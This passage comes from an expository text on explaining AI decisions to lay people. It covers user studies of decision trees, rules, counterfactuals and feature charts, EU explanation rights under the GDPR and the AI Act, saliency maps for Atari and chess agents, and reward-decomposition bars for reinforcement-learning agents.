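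The researchers put twelve forms of explanation on cards, including bar charts of the most important features, similar cases, rules and decision trees. They went through the cards with each participant and answered questions. The participant then picked, ranked and combined cards for a purpose such as deciding whether to trust the AI or finding out how to lower a diabetes risk. The cards showed placeholder values rather than output from a working model. The study therefore shows what people thought of each format, but not how accurately they could use it.

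Some participants liked that the decision tree showed how the AI reached its answer. One called it "the most logical one" but would not have used it to explain a house price to family. Others found it confusing, even though it had only two features and two levels, like the motorway tree, and a researcher had just explained it. One complained that it had "too much information", and another wanted to hide it behind an icon because it looked "more like a program". Jin and colleagues do not say how many people found the tree confusing.

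They also drew the tree as a flowchart, with parts of the picture highlighted in the boxes. In the bird and car tasks, quite a few participants found neither layout helpful and looked only at the highlighted parts. One said that "just the head and the belly" of the bird mattered. These participants in effect read the flowchart as a saliency map and ignored how the tests were connected. People could read a flowchart for a policy that acts on camera images in the same way.

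Many participants noticed that written rules contained basically the same information as the tree. They found rules closer to the way people explain things, and better for telling someone else or writing a report. But long rules were hard to follow, and short ones could be too vague. One participant thought a bird rule "could apply to so many other birds". Some people also mistook the rules for instructions that someone had given the AI. This mistake is especially easy to make with a learned program, because the program looks just like code that a person wrote. A reader might wonder why somebody chose 30 metres as the threshold, when training had produced it.

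The card for a counterfactual explanation showed two cases that differed in a few highlighted features and got different predictions. For houses and diabetes, participants saw it as the most direct guide to improving the result. One said it was the only card they would use to decide on renovations. Some mistook the highlighted features, which were the ones that would have to change, for the most important ones. In the bird task, one participant feared that a picture of a similar species would make them "remember the wrong thing". People also wanted suggestions they could act on, such as renovations within their budget. Telling a patient that they would be at low risk if they were ten years younger doesn't help, so a program that searches for counterfactuals needs information about which features a person can change.

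Of the explanations by features, rules or examples, the most popular was the simplest, a chart or heat map of which features mattered most. Everyone understood it, and participants selected it 143 times out of a possible 248. But some participants drew conclusions that it could not support. One planned to change their diet instead of going to the gym because body weight ranked above exercise. The chart shows how much the model relies on each feature, but it does not show what would happen to a person who changed that feature.

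Many participants looked for their own branch when they saw a tree. One said of the house-price tree that "the only thing we need is to indicate my own position". Jin and colleagues therefore suggest highlighting that branch and hiding deeper levels until someone asks for them. The same participant also wanted to look at other branches to see which changes to the house would affect its price, which is possible if the path is highlighted within the tree but not if it is shown alone.

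### One patient's rule or all the rules

Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree*, compared an explanation of one patient's path with an explanation of the whole tree. They used Australian health records that show whether people developed coronary heart disease within ten years. Their paper illustrates the method with a patient called Mr Bender, whose path is marked here:

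```
heavy smoker?
├─ yes: high risk
└─ no:  high cholesterol?                           ◄
        ├─ yes: high risk
        └─ no:  healthy BMI?                        ◄
                ├─ yes: high HDL cholesterol?
                │       ├─ yes: high risk
                │       └─ no:  low risk
                └─ no:  over 124.5 ml alcohol a day? ◄
                        ├─ yes: high risk           ◄ Mr Bender
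                        └─ no:  low risk
```

BMI is body mass index, a measure of weight relative to height, and HDL is one type of cholesterol. The participants read sentences that a program had generated from a tree, and did not see the tree itself. The local version for Mr Bender would give only the rule that applies to him: he is at high risk because his BMI is not healthy and he drinks more than 124.5 ml of alcohol a day, even if he is not a heavy smoker and his cholesterol is not high. The global version would list all four rules that lead to high risk and add that Mr Bender meets the fourth.

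The words "even if" handle redundant conditions well. The tree would still put Mr Bender at high risk if he did smoke heavily or have high cholesterol, so the procedure from Izza and colleagues would remove both conditions. The "even if" sentence keeps them but shows that they are not the reason for the prediction. Sivaprasad and colleagues used "even if" for a different purpose, adding it to conditions that seem to contradict the prediction, such as a normal BMI in a high-risk patient.

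They recruited 50 people online and analyzed the answers of 49, about four in five of whom were 30 or younger. Each participant read about five patients. The first explanation was a list of important features based on Shapley values. The other four were a local and a global explanation from small trees, and one of each from larger trees. After each explanation, participants ticked the features that they thought had influenced the prediction for that patient, from a list of 11. The researchers scored the answers as follows:

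error = (features wrongly ticked + features wrongly left out) / 11

Participants also rated each explanation. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree), with the error in the last row.

| | Local, small tree | Global, small tree | Local, larger tree | Global, larger tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I understand how the model would behave for another patient" | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
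| The explanation is complete | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| The explanation is too long | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Error | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.30 |

People made more than twice as many errors with the global explanations as with the local ones, and found the global ones longer than necessary, but felt they understood both equally well. The list of important features had an error of 0.12 and an understanding rating of 0.66, neither significantly different from the scores for the local explanation of the same small tree.

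The question in the first row of the table is about another patient. A local explanation contains almost nothing about patients who take a different path through the tree, yet participants felt about as able to predict the model's behavior from one rule as from all of them. Nobody tested whether they could, but a person who has read only Mr Bender's rule cannot know that the tree puts every heavy smoker at high risk.

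The error scores for the global explanations probably exaggerate how badly people understood them, because the researchers counted every feature in the tree as a correct answer, although the question was about the patient. Someone who read that Mr Bender met the fourth rule and ticked only the features in that rule would have lost a point for omitting HDL cholesterol, which the tree never checked for him. By the paper's count, about 85% of the errors with global explanations were features that people left out. Around half the participants or more also left out features that followed "even if", which Sivaprasad and colleagues attribute to ambiguous wording. In Mr Bender's case, leaving them out would be sensible. Other errors were real misunderstandings. With the larger tree, for example, 15 people ticked HDL cholesterol when it was not in the global explanation, perhaps because they confused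 it with another type of cholesterol.

Sivaprasad and colleagues conclude that most people prefer global explanations. They used a clustering algorithm to sort the participants into three groups by their ratings and scores. One group of 11 strongly preferred the local explanations, and another of 16 strongly preferred the global ones but criticized their wording. The remaining 22 also rated the global explanations highest, but by the smallest margin, so the majority depends on a group with only a mild preference. Under the strictest statistical test in the paper, only the 11 who preferred local explanations rated the two kinds differently for completeness and understanding.

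This may not conflict with the wish of Jin and colleagues' participants to see their own position. People who chose the global explanations still got the local one, because each global explanation ended by naming the rule that applied to the patient, like a diagram of a whole tree with one path marked. These people were also reading about strangers, and most were too young to worry about heart disease, so an actual patient might care more about their own rule.

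### A flowchart with an employee in it

A diagram can also show the procedure around a classifier. Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2023), in *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, drew a flowchart of a system that Austria's public employment service planned to use to estimate people's chances of finding work. The system had a short pilot in 2018 but never went into regular use, and legal objections put it on hold. The flowchart follows a fictional job-seeker called Hannah. In outline, it looks like this:

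```
Hannah reports to the employment service
        ↓
the system records her age, gender, education and so on
        ↓
it compares her with young men with secondary education
and turns the differences into points
        ↓
a formula turns the total into a short-term chance of work,
and a second model does the same for the long term
        ↓
three rules assign her to a group: high, medium or low
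        ↓
an employee confirms or corrects the group
        ↓
Hannah is in the medium group
```

People in the medium group would get regular support, such as training. Those in the high group would get less because the service expected them to find work quickly, and those in the low group would go to another facility for more help.

Everyone goes through the same steps, so the flowchart says little about why Hannah ended up in the medium group. The answer is in the points and the formula, which is a logistic regression:

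chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

The formula makes it hard to tell how much a single fact about a person lowered their chance. In an invented example, a deduction of 0.5 would lower a chance of 50% to 38%, but a chance of 88% only to 82%. One participant, a car mechanic, said "I didn't understand the conversion, I don't know the formula". A calculation in a flowchart box can be as hard to follow as the factory scheduler's weighted sums.

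The study had 30 participants, including five who worked for the employment service or similar institutions and five who were looking for work. Most were not experts on algorithms, but 22 had a university degree. Everyone saw the flowchart and the same additional information, which ten read as comments, ten heard from the researcher, and ten revealed by clicking buttons on a web page. Those who heard it could ask questions throughout. Afterwards, without the flowchart, all the participants estimated the chances of three job-seekers and judged whether the decisions were fair. They also explained why the algorithm ranked a man without caring duties above a similar woman who had them.

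Schmude and colleagues analyzed the answers with a framework from education research that lists six signs of understanding: explaining, interpreting, applying, taking perspective, empathizing and reflecting on oneself. Some participants showed as many as four of these in a single answer. People who had read the comments had the most trouble understanding and remembering the explanation, while those who had talked to the researcher showed more empathy, interpretation and self-reflection.

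The advantage of conversation is uncertain, partly because the groups differed. The participant list shows three job-seekers in the spoken group and none in the text group, and job-seekers were more likely to respond with empathy whatever the format. A person can empathize with a job-seeker and still misunderstand how the points work. People in the spoken group also said more, which gave the researchers more to classify. *Applying Interdisciplinary Frameworks to Understand Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2023), a shorter paper on the same study, deliberately leaves out counts of how often each sign appeared. It also acknowledges that the researchers could not easily separate understanding of the algorithm from knowledge of the employment system.

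Participants twice rated how well they understood the algorithm, but the paper does not compare these ratings with their answers, so it gives no evidence of a gap between how well people think they understand and how well they do when tested. Other studies have found such gaps, though in different directions. *Better Together?* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) cites one in which showing people how a model worked improved their test results but could make them feel that they understood less. A later study with similar explanations found the opposite. *Better Together?* also cites a study in which lay people preferred visual explanations but performed better with text, the reverse of the driving study.

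As far as the paper shows, the explanation did not push people toward calling the system fair or unfair, but there was no comparison group without an explanation. People differed in how well they could argue their case. The mechanic who had trouble with the formula had read the comments, and he called one decision fair "because I was of the same opinion". Another mechanic of about the same age, who had heard the spoken version, called a decision unfair, discussed the job market and wondered whether the employee was inexperienced. Others did not want to judge an algorithm by its fairness at all, and one objected that fair is "such a strong moral word".

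The flowchart also omits some reasons to doubt the system's fairness. It has a box in which an employee confirms or corrects the group, but it cannot show how often employees would disagree with the algorithm. *Information That Matters* (2024) summarizes reports' warnings about employees relying too much on the statistics and having too little training in when to overrule them. If employees almost always accepted the algorithm's group, the box would be accurate but would make their review look like a stronger safeguard than it is.

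### What European law requires

The European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), entitles people affected by certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice clarified what this means in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet. According to the legal commentary *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was actually good.

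A court in Vienna thought the customer should receive, among other things, the mathematical formula behind her score, according to a case summary by CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law. The Court of Justice of the European Union instead said that the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that she can understand which of her data it used and how, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Merely handing over an algorithm is not a concise and intelligible enough explanation. The Court added that it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

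Suppose a lender calculates

score = 2 + 0.1 × years at current address − 0.5 × late payments

and accepts anyone who scores at least 1.5. An applicant with two years at the same address and three late payments scores 0.7. The formula alone would probably not satisfy the Court, even though this one is simple. The lender could add that the applicant would have qualified with one late payment instead of three, which corresponds to a counterfactual explanation. But that sentence alone does not reveal that the lender also used the applicant's address history. To show which data counted and how, it could draw the score as bars that add up, like those for the factory scheduler.

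The words "actually applied" may be a problem for surrogates. A company that explained a neural network's decision with a tree that copies the network might struggle to argue that its diagram met the Court's standard, especially if the tree and the network sometimes disagreed.

A company cannot withhold an explanation just by claiming a trade secret. If it believes the information contains one, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the customer's rights against the company's. The Court of Justice only interprets the law, so the Austrian court must decide the customer's case.

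A second right comes from Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies by Agent Liability EU, describes it as a right to ask whoever uses a high-risk AI system to explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person asking. This would suit cases like Hannah's, in which an employee makes the final decision with the help of a score. A passenger who wants to know why a car changed lanes would presumably not have this right.

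It is unclear whether people can use Article 86 yet. The AI Act became generally applicable on August 2, 2026, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) does not list Article 86 among the postponed provisions. But the AI Omnibus amendments, published in July 2026, delayed the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. For uses such as employment and access to essential services, those rules apply from December 2, 2027. The right to an explanation can be read as already existing, or as having no practical effect until then because no system for those uses is formally high-risk. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) leaves the GDPR in force alongside the AI Act, so people can still rely on the GDPR right that the Court of Justice interpreted in 2025.

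## Heat maps of what a game-playing agent attends to

The diagrams in the last section describe people by named facts, such as smoking or late payments. An agent that plays a video game from the screen receives only pixels, so researchers often explain its decisions with heat maps called saliency maps. Jin and colleagues found that lay people tend to like such pictures. A map can reveal that an agent is looking at the wrong thing, but it is much weaker evidence of why the agent chose a particular action.

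### An agent that relied on hints

In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) built an agent to play the game Breakout well for the wrong reason. In Breakout, a paddle at the bottom of the screen bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The researchers added "hint pixels" at the top of every frame, which encoded the action that a strong expert agent would most likely take. They trained one network to copy the expert with these hints on the screen, and another, the control agent, with random values in the same pixels, so it had to learn from the game itself.

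Both agents scored at least as well as humans, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play. The saliency maps were clearly different. In this simplified sketch, ▓ marks the areas that mattered most:

```
hint agent                      control agent

▓▓▓▓           hint pixels      ····           hint pixels
■■■■■■■■■■■■   bricks           ■■■▓▓▓■■■■■■   bricks
     ○         ball                 ▓○▓        ball
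    ▬▬▬        paddle              ▓▬▬▬▓       paddle
```

### Blurring one patch at a time

The method came from research on image classifiers. To find out why a classifier labels a photograph "robin", researchers covered one part at a time with a gray square and measured how much the output changed. The output should change much more when the square covers the robin than when it covers the background. But a gray square also adds something to the picture, and might even raise the classifier's confidence that the picture shows an elephant. Greydanus and colleagues used a blur instead, which removes detail without adding edges.

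Their method has four steps for each frame:

1. **Blur one small patch.** Each pixel becomes (1 − M) × original + M × smoothed, where M is highest at the center of the patch and fades toward 0 around it.
2. **Run the policy again** on the altered frame.
3. **Measure the change.** The network gives every action a score, which it then converts into a probability. The saliency of the patch is S = ½ × Σ (score before − score after)², summed over all the actions.
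4. **Repeat across the screen.** The researchers tested one patch for every five pixels in each direction, which makes 256 patches on a screen of 80 by 80 pixels. They then colored the frame by the results.

Suppose the scores for left, stay and right are 2.0, 0.5 and 1.0. If blurring the ball changes them to 1.0, 0.5 and 2.0, the saliency of that patch is ½ × (1 + 0 + 1) = 1. If blurring an empty corner changes only the score for right, from 1.0 to 1.1, the saliency is 0.005.

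Because the formula squares the changes, a bright patch could have counted for or against the chosen action. An object in a dark patch may still matter to the agent. In Pong, a simple tennis game, one agent's map was bright around its own paddle and mostly dark around the approaching ball. This agent had a memory, and the method blurs only the current frame, so the agent may have worked out the ball's position from earlier frames.

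### What 31 students saw in the maps

Greydanus and colleagues showed videos of the two Breakout agents to 31 university students, whom they describe as non-experts. The students watched the agents play without saliency maps, answered questions, and then watched the same videos with the maps.

| | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent has the more robust strategy | 35.5% | 58.1% |
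| Hint agent has the more robust strategy | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

Without maps, 67.7% of participants thought the hint agent mainly used the ball. With maps, the same share said it mainly used the hint pixels, and many said they had changed their minds because the agent was watching "the green dots". For the control agent, the share who named the ball fell from 41.9% to 32.3%, probably because the maps showed that this agent also followed the paddle and bricks.

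No group watched the videos twice without maps, but a second viewing alone is unlikely to have led two thirds of the students to the hint pixels. Still, 13 of the 31 did not pick the control agent as the more robust one. The questions were about each agent's general strategy, and nobody had to explain or predict any individual move.

The test worked partly because the researchers knew the right answer. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) points out that Greydanus and colleagues verified their maps only in this case, where they had planted the feature themselves. With an ordinary agent, nobody knows in advance what the map should show.

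### Hiding whole objects

A blurred patch can cover half a ghost and part of a wall. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, made maps of whole objects instead. Their program finds each object on the screen, paints over it with the background color and calculates

influence = Q(with the object) − Q(without it)

Here Q is the agent's expected future score if it takes the chosen action. A positive result means the object makes the action look better, so these maps do show whether an object raises or lowers Q.

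Forty people took part in a test of the maps, which used clips of an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man. They correctly judged whether a map belonged to a clip 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a prediction task, half of them saw maps of the last moments before a move and half saw ordinary screenshots. The group with maps was right 58.0% of the time and the group with screenshots 56.5%, which is not a significant difference.

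The results varied widely between clips. In one, Ms. Pac-Man could turn left toward a cherry or continue down toward some pellets. Three quarters of the people with screenshots expected her to go for the cherry, but 60% of those with maps correctly predicted that she would go down. In another clip, the screenshots led to better predictions. Maps may help most when an agent chooses differently from a human player. The people with maps had no screenshots alongside them, and they could not easily see what the objects were.

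### Effects on the chosen action

The next refinement was SARFA, short for Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution, which Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) presented in *Explain Your Move*. It aims to leave out features that affect all actions equally or mainly affect actions other than the chosen one. It first calculates the chosen action's share of the total, before and after hiding a feature:

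p = e^Q(chosen) / Σ e^Q(action)

The drop in this share is Δp. SARFA then compares the other actions with each other. If r is an action's share among these others before the change and r′ its share afterwards, then

D = Σ r′ × ln(r′ / r) and K = 1 / (1 + D)

K is 1 if the other actions keep the same shares, and falls toward 0 as the shares change. The saliency combines both parts:

S = 2 × K × Δp / (K + Δp)

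In an invented motorway example, the car changes lanes because that action has the highest expected score. The last column applies the squared-change formula from Greydanus and colleagues to the same numbers.

| Hidden feature | Change lanes | Slow down | Keep going | Δp | K | SARFA | Squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 0 | | | | |
| Free left lane | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 2.0 |
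| Rain | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.5 |
| Car ahead | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 4.5 |

SARFA clearly improves the map by removing the rain, since every action would be better by the same amount without it. But it also makes the car ahead dimmer than the free lane, because hiding that car mainly makes it more attractive to keep going. For a passenger who expected their own car to keep going, the car ahead should be brighter than the free lane.

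Puri and colleagues tested SARFA with 40 fairly strong chess players, who solved puzzles with or without a heat map for the move that the chess program Stockfish chose.

| | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No map | 56.7% | 77.5 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.4% | 67.0 seconds |
| Blur method of Greydanus and colleagues | 40.8% | 71.0 seconds |
| Object method of Iyer and colleagues | 24.6% | 102.3 seconds |

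Two of the three kinds of map were worse than no map. The paper's text says the object maps were marginally better than no map, but its figures contradict this. Puri and colleagues say the blur maps often confused players by highlighting pieces unrelated to the tactic. The maps served as hints to the right move, so the study tested which hints were useful, not whether players understood how Stockfish chose. SARFA is also one of the four explanations Towers and colleagues compared on Ms. Pac-Man agents. Other researchers have combined saliency maps with reward bars.

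### Changing the game to test the map

By 2019, researchers were using saliency maps to support elaborate explanations of agents' behavior. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), Atrey, Clary and Jensen collected 46 claims based on such maps from 11 papers. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behavior, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some could not be tested, such as the claim that an agent "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

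Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims of their own, using versions of Atari games in which they could move objects and change the score. This avoids a weakness of blurring, which creates screens that the game could never produce and that may make the network behave oddly.

A heat map of a trained Breakout agent lit up around a tunnel in the bricks, but tests did not support the idea that the agent was aiming at it. Good players dig such tunnels so that the ball bounces around above the wall. If the map lit up because the agent was aiming at the tunnel, the bright area should move with the tunnel. Researchers mirrored the wall, and then the ball and paddle as well, but the pattern did not carry over to the tunnel's new position. When they slid the bricks sideways, the brightness around the tunnel depended on where the tunnel was.

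**The agent uses the displayed score as a guide.** In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player's own figure. The researchers fixed the score, made it count down, reset it repeatedly or replaced it with random numbers. These changes did affect the agent, which played worse to varying degrees, usually because it died early. But the map looked much the same whichever change they made, and its brightness did not predict how badly the agent would play.

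In the game Amidar, an enemy's distance from the player was at most weakly related to its brightness on the heat map over 1,000 frames, although nearby enemies had looked brighter to the researchers. The clearest link in the expected direction was a correlation of −0.28, for one of the five enemies. It shrank to −0.03 when the researchers moved that enemy themselves.

Atrey and colleagues call the maps exploratory because they can help people choose what to test but cannot replace the test. They recommend that anyone making a claim based on a map state which object it highlights, what the agent has supposedly learned about that object, and what behavior should result. An experiment could then refute the claim about tunnels.

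The researchers' own experiments covered only two games and one training algorithm. In Breakout, they checked whether the map followed the tunnel, but not whether the agent still aimed at it. The map therefore doesn't support the claim that the agent aims at tunnels, but the agent might still have done so in some positions.

### Checks on maps in 2025 and 2026

More recent work has partly followed this advice. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) add up the saliency of all the pixels in each object and average the result over 50 frames. In Breakout, about 60% of the saliency was on the bricks for agents trained with the algorithms DQN and QR-DQN, compared with about 20% for agents trained with A2C and PPO. The researchers then changed the color of the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN agents failed almost completely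 at times during training, while the others played about as well as before. Changing the color of the score display and the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

This is good evidence that saliency maps can reveal what an agent depends on, especially since three other ways of calculating the maps gave the same pattern for the bricks. But an average over 50 frames describes the whole policy, so it doesn't show that a single map can explain one decision, such as why the paddle just moved left.

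Researchers have also developed checks that need no changes to the game. One is to scramble the network's weights and remake the map. As Saulières explains, the new map should differ clearly from the original, because a map that stays the same cannot depend on what the network learned. Another is to delete the highlighted pixels and see whether the output changes. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) lists several such checks and reports a negative result for maps of programs that detect AI-generated images, though it limits this conclusion to that task. It also criticizes papers that print only a few maps, since readers can't tell from so few whether a map is informative or would highlight the same area in any picture.

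The older practice continues, but with more cautious wording. *TuringPAI* (2026) presents heat maps for two versions of a driving policy with seven camera views. In one scene, the newer version's map highlights a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist, at the front left more clearly than the other map does. The paper says only that this may indicate an additional cue, and calls the comparison qualitative.

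A more fundamental check would compare a heat map with a known mechanism. Maier and colleagues rebuilt the Atari console in software so that researchers can trace how each part of a game's program affects each pixel. They showed that common techniques for making heat maps can run on this software, but they have not yet used it to rank the techniques. The known mechanism is also the console's, not that of an agent that learned to play on it.

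### Predicting an image classifier

The largest recent test with people used image classifiers, not policies. *VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that draws boxes on parts of a photograph. It first finds the fewest of the network's strongest internal features that can reproduce its answer, typically one to seven. For each feature, it blurs larger and larger areas until the feature drops below a threshold, then draws boxes around the blurred area. In a check on 100 images, the boxes typically covered 24% of the picture for one network and 46% for another. The blurring doesn't have to change the classifier's answer, so a box shows what supports an internal feature, but not necessarily what would reverse the decision.

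Geng and colleagues analyzed the answers of 465 people recruited online. In each of three rounds, people studied photographs shown with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, an explanation. They then predicted the classifier's answers for seven new photographs, shown without explanations. The table gives average accuracy over the three rounds. ACE and CRAFT are earlier methods that also mark recurring parts of images.

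| | Husky or wolf | Otter or beaver | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 68.2% | 89.0% | 85.7% |
| Saliency maps | 63.0% | 88.8% | 79.7% |
| ACE | 68.7% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| CRAFT | 60.5% | 89.4% | 78.5% |
| VisionLogic | 85.3% | 98.1% | 83.8% |

With huskies and wolves, where the aim was to detect a bias in the classifier, VisionLogic was significantly better than every alternative, including no explanation. With otters and beavers, it was significantly better than ACE and CRAFT but not significantly better than no explanation, and only 18 people used it. With foxes, where the aim was to understand the classifier's mistakes, none of the explanations improved on having no explanation.

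Saliency maps did not improve accuracy in any of the three tasks, but this may be weak evidence about maps like those for Breakout. The paper calls the maps it tested "bottom-up", which usually means they show what stands out in a picture regardless of the classifier, but it cites a method that does depend on the classifier.

People could also get many answers right just by knowing what the animals look like, which explains why they scored high even without explanations. *AtomEx* (2026) describes a test that makes this harder by not telling participants what the classifier detects. They see a scorecard that gives points for colored parts of a photograph. For one classifier, the red part is worth 5 points and four other parts are worth 2 points each. It answers "yes" at 6 points or more, so red plus any other part is enough, as are any three parts without red. That classifier detects beagles,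 but participants have to predict its answers from the scorecard and six solved examples. Unlike a heat map, the scorecard shows how the highlighted parts combine into a decision.

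## Reward bars and why-not questions for a chosen action

Reward bars split an agent's expected future score into named gains and losses. They can show what a car expects to gain by moving into a free left lane, while a heat map may show only that the car's choice depends on that lane. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues give the example of a racing game in which the agent suddenly swerves. A viewer may not be able to tell whether it swerved to get closer to the goal or to avoid an obstacle.

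### What tipped the choice

The reward that an agent receives during training is often already a sum. The designers of a driving agent might add points for progress and subtract points for fuel and crashes, then pass on a single number. Reward decomposition keeps the parts separate. For each kind of reward c, the agent learns a prediction Q_c(s,a), which is how much reward of that kind it will collect from now on if it takes action a in state s. The expected future score is the total:

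Q(s,a) = Σ Q_c(s,a)

The agent takes the action with the highest total. Suppose the gap on the motorway is short, the left lane is free and the car changes lanes. With invented numbers, the bars might look like this:

```
               change lanes           slow down
travel time    +9  █████████          +4  ████
fuel           -2  ░░                 -4  ░░░░
crash risk     -4  ░░░░               -1  ░
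comfort        -1  ░                   0
total          +2  ██                 -1  ░
```

A passenger who expected the car to slow down can see that slowing down would have been better for safety and comfort, but that the car changed lanes because of travel time. Without the travel time row, the totals would be −7 for changing lanes and −5 for slowing down, so the car would slow down. Without the fuel row, changing lanes would still score higher, 4 to 3.

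Juozapaitis and colleagues also draw a single set of bars for the differences between two actions, here +5, +2, −3 and −1. Because some agents have more than ten kinds of reward, the researchers shorten the list. Their procedure adds up the drawbacks of the chosen action, which come to 4, and then takes its advantages from the largest down until their total exceeds 4. Travel time is worth 5, so it is enough alone. A similar step picks out the drawbacks that made those advantages necessary, here crash risk. The shortened explanation is that the car changed lanes to save time, despite a higher risk of a crash.

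Explanations of close decisions are harder to shorten. If the crash risk of changing lanes were −6 instead of −4, the drawbacks would add up to 6, and only travel time and fuel together would outweigh them. The shortened explanation would then contain all four bars.

Unlike a surrogate, the bars show the numbers that the agent itself adds up and compares. But the agent has to learn the separate predictions during training, so nobody can simply add bars to a finished agent that learned only the total. The bars also don't show what in the traffic makes one action riskier than the other.

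### Bars that predict the wrong future

Each bar is a prediction, and its accuracy depends on how the agent learned it. After every step in training, the computer moves Q_c(s,a) part of the way toward

R_c + γ × Q_c(s′,a′)

This is the reward of kind c that the agent just received, plus the prediction for the next state s′ and next action a′. The factor γ is a little below 1, so that later rewards count for less. Training methods differ in which next action they use:

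- HRA uses the action that is best for reward c alone.
- Decomposed SARSA uses the action the agent takes next in training, which is sometimes a random one, because agents learn partly by trying things out.
- Decomposed reward Q-learning uses the action with the highest total.

Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that the last of these arrives at the correct value for every bar, at least in problems small enough to store a separate number for each state and action. HRA can go badly wrong. In a small grid game, an HRA agent directly below a treasure kept walking into a wall until the game ended. Its bars showed that it expected extra gold after every move except the one that would take the treasure and finish the game. The prediction for gold was calculated as if the agent would fetch the gold next, and the prediction for treasure as if it would take the treasure, but the agent did neither.

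Those bars accurately showed how the agent made its choice, because it added up those numbers, but they poorly predicted what would happen next. Juozapaitis and colleagues designed their displays for engineers, who can use such a mismatch to find a fault, but a passenger could easily take the bars as a forecast.

### Bars, maps, both or neither

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested reward bars on 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. About half the participants studied engineering, and 97 had played real-time strategy games for at least ten hours, so the group was probably more comfortable with charts and game tactics than most non-experts.

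The researchers built a simple strategy game in which the agent controls a tank in the middle of a map with four quadrants and must attack an object in one of them. It gains points when enemies take damage and loses points when it or its allies do. Once it destroys something, it moves to a new map with its remaining health. Each possible attack had six reward bars, one for damaging and one for destroying each of three types of object (enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities).

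One group of participants saw only the game and the score. The other three groups also saw saliency maps, reward bars, or both. To make the maps, the researchers changed one property of an object at a time, such as its health or whose side it was on, and measured how much a bar changed.

At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which object the agent would attack, then saw what it did, along with any explanation. The predictions therefore tested what people had learned from earlier explanations. At the end, everyone described in their own words how the agent made its decisions.

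A longer report on the same experiment, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), explains how the researchers scored these descriptions. A participant earned 25% for each of four ideas: the agent acts consistently, tries to maximize its score, attacks enemies rather than friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. The researchers added a little for finer points and subtracted a little for mistakes.

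People who saw both explanations described the agent significantly better than those who saw neither (p = .005). The statistics in the longer report imply an average gap of about 23 percentage points. Neither explanation alone was clearly better than none. The researchers also compared everyone who saw the bars with everyone who did not, and those who saw them did significantly better (p = .012). The same comparison for maps was not significant (p = .086). The bars may have contributed more than the maps, but each of these comparisons includes the people who saw both.

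### An expected penalty that never came

The agent's reward bars often showed heavy predicted losses from harming allies, even for attacks on enemies, although the trained agent seemed never to attack an ally when it had another option. Anderson and colleagues call this flaw paranoia and trace it to the training method, SARSA. During training, the agent sometimes attacked allies at random, and its predictions included the losses from doing so again. Those predictions did not change when the random moves stopped after training.

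All eight participants who noticed the problem had seen the bars. One wrote that the agent "appears to be afraid" of a future map full of friendly forts. Half of the participants saw bars, so if bars made no difference, the chance that all eight would come from that half would be about 1 in 256. Still, only about one in eight of the participants who saw bars mentioned the problem.

The maps may have helped people notice that the agent behaved differently when it was close to destruction. Ten of the 15 people who wrote this had seen maps, but the evidence is weak because seven or eight would be expected by chance.

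### When more explanation made predictions worse

The explanations had no such clear benefit for people's predictions. Accuracy varied greatly from one decision to the next, and no group improved during the session. For four decisions, at least 75% of the people who saw no explanation predicted correctly, so an explanation could add little. For some others, no group did better than guessing among the four quadrants.

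Bars seemed to help when there was an enemy tank on the map. Many people expected the agent to attack the tank to protect a friendly city, but the agent ignored tanks unless there was no other enemy. For one of these decisions, 13 of the 19 people who predicted correctly had seen bars. None of the six kinds of reward was for damaging a tank, so even the labels on the bars were a clue. For another decision, where the agent chose neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, everyone who had seen only bars was wrong.

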